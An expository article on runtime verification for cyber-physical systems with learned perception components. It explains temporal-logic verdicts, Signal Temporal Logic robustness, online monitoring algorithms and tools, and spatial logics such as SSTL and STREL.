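# Runtime verification and spatio-temporal logics for cyber-physical systems with learned components

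## What is monitored and what a monitor can decide

Runtime verification means checking a system against a precisely stated requirement, either while the system runs or afterwards on a recording. It grew out of the verification of software and digital circuits. Since 2004 researchers have extended it to cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as cars, drones and robot arms. Many of these machines now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

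Engineers cannot completely check a car that relies on a neural network before it goes on the road. They can, however, specify some of the properties it should have in a formal language and install a program that checks them during every drive. To check that the car keeps clear of pedestrians, the program needs the pedestrians' positions, and often the only source for these is the same neural network whose mistakes worry the engineers. The main question of the field is how to state a property precisely under these conditions.

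### A car with a camera

Take a car with a forward-facing camera. A neural object detector turns each image into a list of objects. A tracker links these lists over time and gives each object an identity, so that the pedestrian in one image and the pedestrian in the next count as the same person. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a brake controller carries out the planner's requests to slow down. A monitor can read signals at every stage:

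| Stage | Signals a monitor can read |
|---|---|
| Camera | Images with time stamps |
| Object detector | For each image, a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence |
| Tracker | Identity, class, estimated distance and estimated speed of each object |
| Planner | Intended path, requested deceleration |
| Brake and wheels | Brake pressure, the car's own speed |

A trace is the time-stamped record of the values that a monitor reads. A predicate is the smallest statement about a trace, true or false at one moment, such as "the gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds 5 metres". A specification combines predicates into a property in a formal language, so that a program, the monitor, can decide whether a trace satisfies it. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. An online monitor does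 this during the drive and must process values as they arrive, with limited memory and computing time. An offline monitor works on a finished recording and can move back and forth in it.

No row of the table holds the ground truth, the actual state of the road. Human labels stand in for it in recorded data, but a car in traffic has no labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an execution as a sequence of true states of the world. A sensor maps each state to an observation, a trained network maps the observation to a vector of numbers, and the trace consists of those vectors. In the paper, a monitor counts as semantically correct if its verdicts agree with those the true states would have produced. The same standard fits the car, where the monitor uses the tracker's estimated gap instead of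 the real one.

### Properties that extend over time

Temporal logics combine predicates into longer statements using a handful of operators, three of which are used most. "Always" requires a predicate to hold at every moment from now on, as in "the gap to the vehicle ahead always exceeds 5 metres". "Eventually" requires a predicate to hold at some moment, now or later, as in "the car eventually comes to a standstill". "Until" joins two predicates and requires the first to hold continuously up to a moment when the second is true, as in "the brake stays on until the pedestrian has left the lane". In the usual reading, the second predicate must be true at some point, so a car that brakes forever in front of a pedestrian who never moves violates the property.

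Operators can be nested and can have time limits. For example, "Whenever a pedestrian is in the lane, the brake comes on within 2 seconds" is an "always" with a time-limited "eventually" inside it. Signal Temporal Logic gives such sentences a formal syntax and defines a number, called robustness, that measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates them.

### Between testing and proof

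Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an automatic kind of proof that examines every possible run of a mathematical model of a system. In testing, engineers run the real system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. A runtime monitor examines only the run that the system happens to produce. Leucker and Schallhart express the difference between model checking and monitoring in terms of formal languages. Model checking has to establish that one set of traces lies inside another, while a monitor only has to determine whether a single trace belongs to a set, which often takes much less computation.

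Because a monitor works on a single run, it also needs no model, which for a car is the bigger advantage. In *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) consider complete formal verification "impossible, if not meaningless" for systems that interact with a physical world of which no practically exact model exists. A proof about the camera car would need a model of street scenes and of the image that each scene produces. A monitor needs neither, because the real street and camera provide the scenes and images during the run.

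A monitor's verdict covers only the present run. A thousand drives without an alarm may count as statistical evidence, but they prove nothing about the next drive. A monitor in the strict sense also only reports, so the car's response to an alarm has to be engineered separately.

The other limit is observability. *Runtime Monitoring*, an entry in the Austrian Institute of Technology's catalogue of verification patterns, restricts the method to traces that contain every signal the requirement mentions. Its example is automated valet parking, where the trace holds the position, speed and turning angle of the parking car and the positions, speeds and directions of the other moving objects. A simulator can supply the other objects' positions exactly. In a real car park, a detector and a tracker estimate them, so the condition is met only in a formal sense. The trace contains every position the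 system has estimated, right or wrong, but nothing for an object it has missed.

Monitoring is harder to distinguish from testing than from proof. Engineers can run an offline monitor over recordings from a test campaign, and Bartocci and colleagues note that most of the techniques they survey come from simulation at design time. Leucker and Schallhart use the phrase "testing forever" for a monitor that stays in the finished product.

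### Three verdicts

Suppose an online monitor checks whether the gap always exceeds 5 metres. Ten minutes into the drive, the gap has never been below 8 metres, but the monitor cannot yet report that the car satisfies the property, because the gap may shrink to 4 metres in the next second. If it does, the monitor can immediately report a violation, which nothing later in the drive can undo. If the property is instead that the car eventually stops, the monitor can report satisfaction at the first standstill, but it cannot report a violation however long the car has driven without stopping, because the car may still stop later.

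Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turn this into a definition for Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), the standard logic with these operators. Given a finite trace *u* and a property φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- violated, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- undecided in all other cases.

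The sentence about the brake and the pedestrian can receive any of the three verdicts. The verdict is undecided while the pedestrian is in the lane and the brake is on. It changes to satisfied when the pedestrian leaves, or to violated if the brake comes off first.

Leucker and Schallhart state two maxims that such a monitor should obey, impartiality and anticipation. An impartial monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation of the trace could still lead to a different one. An anticipatory monitor gives the final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to it. Bauer and colleagues show how to translate any LTL property into a finite-state machine that satisfies both maxims. The machine reads one state of the trace at a time and outputs one of the three verdicts.

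A monitor cannot work out the verdict on a property from the verdicts on its parts alone. Consider "the brake is eventually on, or the brake is eventually off". Before the drive starts, each half is undecided, yet the whole is certain to hold. If the second half is replaced with "the horn eventually sounds", both halves are still undecided, but so is the whole. No rule for "or" that uses only the two verdicts can get both cases right. Earlier work took this as proof that the three-valued logic could not be defined from the parts of a formula. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show, with machine-checked proofs, that it can be if the definition assigns each part a set of traces instead of a verdict. They also argue that "undecided" should be read as the absence of a verdict, because the car's behaviour continues after the observation stops.

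Time limits let a monitor settle properties that it otherwise could not. If the property says that the gap exceeds 5 metres at every moment of the next 60 seconds, then after 60 seconds without a violation the verdict is satisfied, because nothing that happens later can change it. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for generating monitors, gives the rule for computing the longest possible wait, called the horizon. A predicate needs no wait, and each operator with a time limit adds its upper limit to the longest wait among its parts. The property "During the next 60 seconds, whenever a pedestrian is in the lane, the brake comes on within 2 seconds" therefore has a horizon of 62 seconds. The monitor may detect a violation much sooner, 2 seconds after the first pedestrian for whom the car fails to brake enters the lane.

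Without the 2-second limit, and with no end to the "always", no finite trace can show that the same requirement is satisfied or violated, so it is useless to an online monitor. If the car has not braked yet, it may still do so later, and if it has braked for every pedestrian so far, another may come. This is a practical reason for engineers to attach deadlines to their requirements. With the 2-second limit, the monitor can repeatedly evaluate the part inside the "always" for the moment 2 seconds earlier and report every failure with a 2-second delay.

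Offline monitors often drop the third verdict, "undecided". In the convention Bartocci and colleagues use for finished recordings, "always" holds if no violation occurred before the recording ended, and "eventually" fails if the awaited event had not occurred by then. An online monitor would return "undecided" for both at the same point. So "satisfied" in an offline report may mean only that the recording contains no violation.

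Here, "undecided" expresses uncertainty about the future. The definition takes the recorded past as given and has no verdict for a predicate whose value the monitor could not observe. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for this case, including one for a property that may stay unknown but that the monitor can no longer find violated. These verdicts help only if the monitor has some indication that information is missing, and a neural detector that overlooks a pedestrian gives no such indication.

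### Detections, tracks and accuracy scores

A detection consists of a bounding box (a rectangle, or a cuboid in three dimensions, that encloses the object), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system normally discards detections with confidence below a threshold. The tracker then adds identities to produce an object stream, a sequence of frames that each contain a varying number of objects with identity, class, confidence and position. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The frame at 0.04 seconds contains three objects, and object 2 is a cyclist with a probability of 0.57.

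It matters which of these stages the monitor reads from. A detector's confidence in a plainly visible object can drop below the threshold for a frame because of blur or a change of light, and trackers commonly fill such gaps. The tracker in *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video, fills in a predicted box for at most two consecutive frames, because longer windows of 5 or 8 frames left stale boxes in the output and lowered accuracy in pilot runs. A monitor that reads the output of such a tracker receives a continuous series of boxes even when the detector briefly missed the object.

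Developers usually rate detectors with scores computed frame by frame against ground-truth boxes. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over the classes. None of these scores depends on the order of the frames. If a detector misses a stopped car in 14 of the 1,000 frames in which it is in view, the detector's recall for that car is 98.6 per cent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. That difference determines whether there is a crash in the scenario that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses, where the tracker loses a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses and 5 more lead to a collision.

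Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how little the standard score, mAP, changes when detections come late. They deleted the first five detections of every object from an ordinary detector's output on 120 video clips, to simulate slower detection. The mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while their own measure, an average of the number of frames before the first detection, rose from 9.0 to 13.8. They deleted about 3,600 detections in a set with about 102,000 labelled objects, so a score that weights all frames equally could hardly change, even though the first frames matter most when a car has to brake.

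Long errors also occur in current systems. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compared tracked detections with human labels on two public driving datasets. In one recording, no detection matched a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, a phantom object stayed some 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Braking for the phantom would have been moderate in any single frame, at most 1.6 m/s², but over the whole episode it would have needlessly slowed the car by about 26 km/h. Kaul and colleagues computed these figures from recordings, with no planner reacting to the errors, so they indicate how serious an error could have been, not what a car would have done. They also found that between 65 and 93 per cent of all errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. Standard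 detection and tracking scores do not reflect this because they weigh every error the same.

A temporal specification can express what such scores leave out, for instance that the system never misses a vehicle in the lane ten times in a row. Whether a monitor can check it on the road depends on the error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a cyclist in the KITTI frames whom the detector relabels as a pedestrian two frames later. This breaks the requirement that an object keep its class until it disappears, and a monitor can detect the violation from the object stream alone, without ground-truth labels. The vehicle that went unmatched for 16 seconds is harder to detect. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors that use laser scans, points out that the planner receives no indication of such a miss. The monitor receives none either, because if the tracker's output contains no vehicle ahead,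 "the gap to every tracked vehicle exceeds 5 metres" is true for the whole 16 seconds, however close the real vehicle comes.

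## Monitoring continuous signals with Signal Temporal Logic, 2004 onward

LTL, the logic for which Bauer and colleagues defined their three verdicts, specifies the order of events but not the time between them. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, where order is often all that matters. In 1990 Ron Koymans added time limits to the operators, and the resulting Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) lets an engineer require the brake to come on within 2 seconds. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), a paper on a monitoring tool, presents Signal Temporal Logic (STL) as the next step, adding predicates over real numbers.

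LTL and MTL start from propositions that are either true or false, but a car's sensors measure gaps, speeds and pressures, so these values must first be converted into propositions. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) extended a real-time logic with bounded time intervals by adding a fixed mapping from continuous values to propositions, which made the thresholds part of the specification. A later journal article by Maler and Ničković gives an example from electronic circuits in which a signal *x* must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger rises, *x* must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

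### Syntax and Boolean meaning

An STL formula refers to a fixed set of real-valued signals, written together as *x*. Four rules generate all formulas that look into the future:

φ ::= f(x) > c | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here f is any function that turns the signal values at one moment into a number, c is a constant, and a and b are time limits. The rules for truth at a time *t* follow the same four cases:

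- f(x) > c holds if f, computed from the values at time *t*, exceeds c.
- ¬φ ("not φ") holds if φ does not.
- φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") holds if at least one of the two holds.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds at some moment *t*′ between *t* + a and *t* + b, and φ holds at every moment from *t* up to *t*′.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, stands for "true until φ" with the same time limits, and "always", G[a,b] φ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. "And" and "if … then" are defined from "not" and "or" in the usual way. For example, "the gap stays above 5 metres for 1.5 seconds" is written G[0,1.5] (gap > 5).

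Suppose the camera car records gaps of 9.0, 7.2, 5.5 and 6.1 metres at half-second steps, starting at time 0. All four exceed 5 metres, so the property holds at time 0. This result depends on an assumption about what happened between the samples. A discrete-time monitor checks only the samples. A dense-time monitor of the kind Yamaguchi and colleagues describe treats each value as constant until the next one arrives. Neither would detect a dip to 4.8 metres at 1.2 seconds if the gap recovered by the next sample.

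### Robustness

The Boolean answer is also the same whether the smallest gap was 5.5 metres or 50. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced it with a number for signals whose values have a distance defined between them. The natural number to want is the distance from the observed signal to the nearest signal that would change the verdict. Because this distance is hard to compute, Fainekos and Pappas defined a recursion over the formula whose result never exceeds it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, adapted the idea to STL. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time *t*, the recursion is:

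- ρ(f(x) > c, t) = f(x(t)) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same interval
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ in that interval, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′

"And" takes the smaller of its two values. In dense time, least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds replace maxima and minima.

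The recorded gaps exceed 5 metres by 4.0, 2.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres. "Always" takes the minimum of these margins, so the robustness is 0.5. A positive value guarantees that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that the trace violates it. A value of zero is compatible with either, because at 5 metres "gap > 5" is false and its negation is true, yet both have robustness 0. Some definitions count zero as satisfied by convention.

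A robustness of 0.5 metres also guarantees that the property would still hold if every recorded gap changed by less than 0.5 metres, up or down. The guarantee covers only changes to the recorded gap, so a tracker that overestimates the distance by 0.6 metres can hide a real violation. The true distance to a violation may also be larger than the robustness. For example, the property "the gap exceeds 5 metres or it does not" can never fail, but at a gap of 5.5 metres the recursion returns 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and −0.5.

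Nested formulas work in the same way, from the inside out. Take "whenever the gap is short, braking starts within 0.5 seconds", and let a short gap mean less than 6 metres and braking mean a deceleration above 2 m/s². Over the first second the formula is

G[0,1] (gap < 6 → F[0,0.5] (deceleration > 2)).

An "if … then" is true when its condition fails or its consequence holds, so its robustness is the larger of the two corresponding margins. With decelerations of 0, 0, 1.0 and 3.0 m/s², the calculation runs as follows:

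| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Margin by which the gap is not short | Best braking margin within 0.5 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | | | |

The robustness is the minimum of the last column, 1.0. At 0 and 0.5 seconds, the property holds only because the gap is not short yet. At 1.0 second, the gap is short, and the property holds because braking is recorded at 1.5 seconds.

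### Evaluating a formula while the car drives

Both example formulas have a horizon of 1.5 seconds, and the simplest online monitor reports every robustness value with that delay. Yamaguchi and colleagues construct such a monitor by rewriting future operators as past ones, a step they call pastification. The part of the braking property inside the "always" becomes "if the gap was short half a second ago, the deceleration has exceeded 2 m/s² at some point since then." A monitor can evaluate this condition immediately from values it already holds, but the result applies to the situation half a second ago, so the delay remains.

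Engineers can also write requirements with past operators from the start. "Once" is the past counterpart of "eventually", "historically" of "always", and "since" of "until". Ulus gives the example of a household robot that should issue a warning if a door has been open for the last five minutes and nobody has suppressed the warning. Such a condition is either true or false at every moment because it depends only on what has happened so far. The choice between past and future operators is partly a matter of wording, but when a requirement says that the car must react to a short gap, a monitor cannot detect the braking before it happens, however the requirement is written.

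Most of the computing effort goes into finding minima and maxima over moving windows. For a window of 1,000 samples, a naive monitor makes about 1,000 comparisons each time a sample arrives. An algorithm that Daniel Lemire published in 2006 avoids most of them. To find a minimum, the monitor keeps a list of the values that could still become the minimum of a later window. When a new value arrives, the monitor deletes every older value that is at least as large, since the new one will stay in the window longer. It also deletes the first value in the list once that value has left the window. The first entry is always the current minimum. On the margins 4.0, 2.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the list is [4.0], then [2.2], then [0.5], then [0.5, 1.1]. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window.

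### Bounds for a window that is still open

Waiting for the whole horizon wastes time when the outcome is already certain. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015; journal version 2017), Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues compute an interval instead of a single number. It runs from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation of the trace could produce. Both ends of a predicate's interval equal its margin at times already observed, and they are the smallest and largest margins the signal could have at future times. The monitor then applies the rules for robustness to the lower and upper ends separately, and negation swaps the ends and changes their signs.

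Suppose the tracker's estimate of the gap always lies between 0 and 100 metres, so the margin over 5 metres lies between −5 and 95. The bounds for G[0,1.5] (gap > 5) at time 0 then develop as follows:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Margin (m) | Lower bound (m) | Upper bound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.2 | −5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −5.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

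For an "always", the upper bound falls with each new low, while the lower bound stays at the worst possible value until the last sample. If the third gap had been 4.6 metres, the upper bound would have dropped to −0.4 and the monitor could have reported a violation at 1.0 second, half a second before the window closed. For an "eventually", the lower bound rises instead, so a monitor can report success early. The verdict is satisfied if the lower bound is positive, violated if the upper bound is negative, and undecided if zero lies between them.

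The recursion gives too wide an interval when a formula uses the same future value twice, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it yields exactly the interval of possible values. For "the gap exceeds 5 metres or it does not", evaluated at a future moment, the recursion gives a lower bound of −5, but no gap can make the robustness negative. The interval still contains the right value, so a monitor that uses it may report late but never wrongly.

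The interval also allows for continuations that no car could produce, such as a gap that drops from 5.5 metres to 0 within half a second. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) adds a model of the system's dynamics and does part of the computation in advance. A monitor can then decide some cases earlier, but its verdict depends on the model being correct.

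Early verdicts are most useful in simulation, where a monitor can stop a run once its outcome is clear. Deshmukh and colleagues simulated a diesel engine's air system 1,000 times and checked for overshoot. With one set of parameters, 801 runs ended early and total simulation time fell from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. They also compared their incremental algorithm with one that recomputes everything at each step, using nine test properties for student robot controllers. On eight properties, recomputing took 45 to 84 times as long. On the ninth, it took about 13 times as long. The incremental algorithm still added about 25 minutes to 253 minutes of simulation on that property, far more than the overhead of under 1 per cent they report as their general result.

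A Boolean monitor can also finish early. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, compile STL formulas into Lustre, a programming language whose industrial variant is used in aviation. The monitor runs in step with the controller it checks, and a model checker can examine the same code before deployment. They simulate, in half-second steps, a car following another that brakes from 20 m/s to a standstill. One property requires that, for each of steps 2 to 6, the gap between the cars is at least 6 metres at some point one to four steps later. The horizon is ten steps, but the monitor reports success at step 7, the earliest step at which the requirement for step 6 can be met.

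### Tools and their speed

The tools published in 2026 are compared with RTAMT, the monitoring library by Yamaguchi and colleagues. When they introduced it in 2020, they knew of no other tool that computed STL robustness online with both future and past operators and worked with the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform for robots. Their 2025 paper reports that the slowest configuration takes about 0.5 milliseconds per sample. It also uses a simulated household robot to show what a set of monitors can reveal about a fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the planner wrong waypoints, which made the robot run into a desk. The planner monitor reported a violation before the collision monitor did, and the perception and control monitors reported none.

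Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, present a library written in Rust that offers four kinds of output from one formula: delayed Boolean verdicts, delayed robustness, Boolean verdicts as early as possible, and robustness bounds. Each operator in the formula keeps a cache of results from its parts, and "always" and "eventually" also use Lemire's algorithm. On a laptop, with a slow test wave sampled once a second, they measured these average times per sample:

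| Property | Robustness, MSTLO (µs) | Robustness, RTAMT in discrete time (µs) | Bounds, MSTLO (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| For 1,000 s, whenever x exceeds 0.5 it falls below 0 within 100 s | 0.29 | 4.8 | 469 |
| x stays below 0.5 until it falls below 0, within 1,000 s | 4.4 | 218 | 2,730 |

The bounds take a lot of computation because a monitor can rarely discard an older interval when a new one arrives. The two intervals often overlap, and then neither is clearly smaller. As a result, the bounds for the nested property in the second row take about 1,600 times as much computation as the delayed value.

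Ulus's tool, Reelay, accepts only past operators. It translates a formula into a graph of small computations, merges repeated parts, and stores periods of time as intervals instead of listing every time step, so its speed hardly depends on the formula's time bounds. When Ulus raised the bounds in one robustness benchmark from 10 to 1,000 steps, Reelay stayed at about 0.4 microseconds per message, while an application built on RTAMT went from 15 to 144 microseconds. On another group of properties, the RTAMT application did not finish within the time allowed. Thomsen and colleagues also found that RTAMT's discrete-time monitor slows down in proportion to the length of the time window for "always" and to the square of that length for "until".

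These results don't allow a direct comparison of the two newer tools, because they ran on different computers with different formulas, and Reelay's times include parsing text messages. Thomsen and colleagues mention RTAMT as the only existing tool optimised for online STL monitoring and do not test Reelay. They also concede that part of their tool's lead over RTAMT probably comes from RTAMT's heavier use of Python, a slower language.

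Any of these tools is fast enough to monitor a single property on a car. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds per image, and even the slowest entry in the table takes less than 3. Fifty copies of that monitor, one for each object in a busy street, would take about 137 milliseconds per image, so the time needed to handle bounds starts to matter once a property has to hold for many objects.

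Hardware monitors are meant to keep up with a processor without taking computing time from it. Researchers have often built them on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. In *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026) argue that FPGAs are slower and larger than fixed circuits, take long to reconfigure, and have limited bandwidth to the processor. Their design is a fixed circuit that can sit on the same chip as the processor and receives each new property to check as a short program.

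Each unit in the circuit holds a queue of verdicts marked "true", "false" or "maybe", one for each recent time step. For an "always" with limits of 2 and 5 steps, a false input turns every "maybe" that is 2 to 5 steps old into "false", because the present step falls within the window of each. A true input turns only the "maybe" that is 5 steps old into "true", since its window has just closed without a violation. A monitor with up to 16 propositions and time limits of up to 256 steps would occupy an estimated 0.55 square millimetres and process 1.25 billion events a second, based on circuit synthesis and simulation rather than a manufactured chip. At that rate, 256 steps cover only about 0.2 microseconds, so the design suits properties of individual processor instructions. For a gap measured twice a second, 256 steps would cover about two minutes. However, the monitor accepts only true and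 false inputs and does not compute robustness, so another circuit or program would first have to compare the gap with 5 metres.

### One bad moment and mixed units

Critics of robustness object that a minimum over time reflects only the worst moment. If the gap must stay above 5 metres, a car that keeps a constant gap of 5.5 metres for 1.5 seconds has a robustness of 0.5, and so does a car whose gap starts at 9.0 metres and falls to 5.5 for a single sample. One faulty reading can therefore determine the result for the whole window.

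Averaging the margins would distinguish the two traces, but a positive result would no longer guarantee that a trace satisfies the property. The mean of the four margins is 1.95 metres, against 0.5 for the constant gap. If the third gap had been 4.5 metres instead of 5.5, the trace would violate the property, but the mean would still be 1.7. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention a version of STL with averaged operators, which measures how often a condition holds within a window. This helps engineers compare or tune controllers, but for a collision alarm, the worst moment is usually the right one to report.

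The minimum also leaves out timing. The braking example has a reasonable robustness of 1.0, but the deceleration first exceeds 2 m/s² at 1.5 seconds, exactly when the half-second allowance runs out, so any further delay would have violated the property. Donzé and Maler introduced a companion measure, time robustness, which is the amount by which a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes. In this example it would be zero.

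Some requirements concern the shape of a signal, such as whether the brakes make the car's speed oscillate. In STL, an engineer has to describe an oscillation with thresholds at many separate moments. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, propose a logic whose predicates refer to the strength of a signal's frequency components over time. In tests on requirements for a drone and an aircraft, constant offsets and high-frequency noise affected its verdicts much less than those of STL templates, while white noise affected both about equally. Their monitor works on finished recordings, so it does not yet replace an online STL monitor.

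The braking table illustrates the objection about units, because its last column contains two values in metres and one in m/s². The minimum of 3.0 m, 1.2 m and 1.0 m/s² has no physical meaning. If the engineer records deceleration in cm/s², the braking margin at 1.0 second becomes 100, and the robustness changes from 1.0 to 1.2. The supposed worst moment then moves from 1.0 second, when the gap was short, to 0.5 seconds, when it was not. Multiplying a margin by a positive constant never changes its sign, so the verdict stays the same, but the robustness value can change, and so can any ranking of traces by how close they came to a violation.

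An engineer can reduce the problem by dividing each margin by a typical value, such as 10 metres for gaps and 5 m/s² for decelerations. This makes the margins comparable but builds a judgement about their relative importance into the formula. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose interface-aware STL, which distinguishes a system's inputs from its outputs. One of its measures, output robustness, holds the inputs fixed and measures only how far the outputs could change. If the gap is an input and the deceleration an output, the first two rows of the braking table become infinite, because the property holds there whatever the brakes do. Only the third row remains finite, so the result is 1.0 m/s² in any consistent choice of units. An infinite result for a whole drive also means that the gap was never short and the test never exercised the brakes. The method works less well when a formula contains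 several outputs with different units.

### A fixed list of signals

All of this assumes that the signals in a formula exist throughout the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues monitor a collision property in their robot simulation that is a conjunction, with one clause for every other agent, obstacle and prohibited region. Each clause requires the robot's distance from that item to exceed a threshold for 3 seconds. The positions come from the simulator, so whoever writes the formula can list every item in advance.

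The objects on a street do not form a fixed list. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after 3 seconds has no measured distance to the car before then, or after leaving the camera's view. An engineer could reserve signals for 20 pedestrians and fill the unused ones with a large default distance, but the formula would miss a twenty-first pedestrian. If the tracker reuses a place in the list, one signal may also describe a child in one second and a cyclist in the next. A single signal for the distance to the nearest object removes the limit on the number of pedestrians and is enough to express "the gap always exceeds 5 metres". However, it does not identify the object, so a formula using only this signal cannot express that the car waits until the same pedestrian who entered the lane has left it.

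That sentence needs a "for every" variable that refers to one pedestrian across several frames. Reelay lets users write "for every" and "there exists" over text values such as identifiers, including ones that first appear during the run. So far this works only with Boolean verdicts, not with robustness, and formulas can test these values only for equality. Logics for perception go further and quantify over the objects detected in each frame, together with their classes, confidences and positions.

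## Adding space to temporal logic for networks of sensors and vehicles, 2014 onward

Unlike the objects on a street, the members of a vehicle fleet or sensor network form a fixed list known in advance, and each member reports its own measurements. An STL formula can refer to all these signals, but STL has no operators for where the members are or which of them can communicate. An engineer could write out every combination by hand for four vehicles, but this is impractical for 400 vehicles whose radio links come and go.

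Several spatio-temporal logics treat space as a weighted graph. Each node, called a location, stands for a sensor or vehicle and has its own signals. An edge joins two neighbouring locations, and its weight can be the distance between them. A formula is true or false at a particular location and time, not just at a particular time.

### Fixed graphs and quad trees

In 2014, Luca Bortolussi and Laura Nenzi extended STL to signals at a set of locations, resulting in Signal Spatio-Temporal Logic (SSTL). *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (Nenzi, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2017) describes its two spatial operators. "Somewhere" requires a property to hold at one or more locations within a given distance. "Surrounded" requires a location to lie in a region with one property, enclosed by locations with another. In a bike-sharing system, one of the paper's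 case studies, SSTL can express that whenever a station is empty, some station within 500 metres will have a bike within ten minutes. The graph of locations has to stay the same throughout, so SSTL is suited to fixed stations but not to moving bikes.

SpaTeL, which Haghighi, Jones and colleagues published in 2015, divides a square area into four quadrants, each quadrant into four smaller ones, and so on. Three rounds of division give a grid of 8 by 8 cells. *Robotic Swarm Control from Spatio-Temporal Specifications* (2016) describes SpaTeL formulas as STL formulas in which statements about this tree of quadrants replace the predicates. The formulas can describe patterns such as a checkerboard whose tiles periodically swap colours. Temporal operators cannot appear inside the spatial statements, so an engineer who wants to require that some single quadrant stays empty for five seconds has to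 list the quadrants one by one.

### Reach and escape

Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL), first presented in 2017, allows the graph to change during the run. Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, give its syntax as

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[t1,t2] ψ | φ S[t1,t2] ψ | φ R[d1,d2] ψ | E[d1,d2] φ

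Here μ is a predicate, U is "until" and S is "since". All three have the same meaning as in STL and are evaluated at each location separately. R is "reach" and E is "escape". Both depend on routes, which are sequences of locations where each has an edge to the next. The engineer chooses a function that assigns a length to every edge. This can be the distance in metres, or 1 for every edge, in which case the length of a route is its number of hops.

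- φ R[d1,d2] ψ holds at a location if some route from it leads to a location where ψ holds, φ holds at every earlier location on the route, and the length of the route lies between d1 and d2.
- E[d1,d2] φ holds at a location if some route from it leads to another point in the network, φ holds at every location on the route including both ends, and the shortest distance between the two ends lies between d1 and d2.

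Reach measures the length of a route, while escape measures the distance between its ends. Suppose vehicles A, B and C all have direct links to each other. The route from A through B to C is two hops long, so C counts for a reach operator that requires at least two hops. C does not count for an escape operator with the same limits, because it is only one hop from A. Even A itself counts for reach, since the route from A to B and back is two hops long. A requirement that something be far away therefore needs escape. Nenzi and colleagues use escape to find the locations in a sensor network from which a route with low humidity and low pollution leads at least a given distance away.

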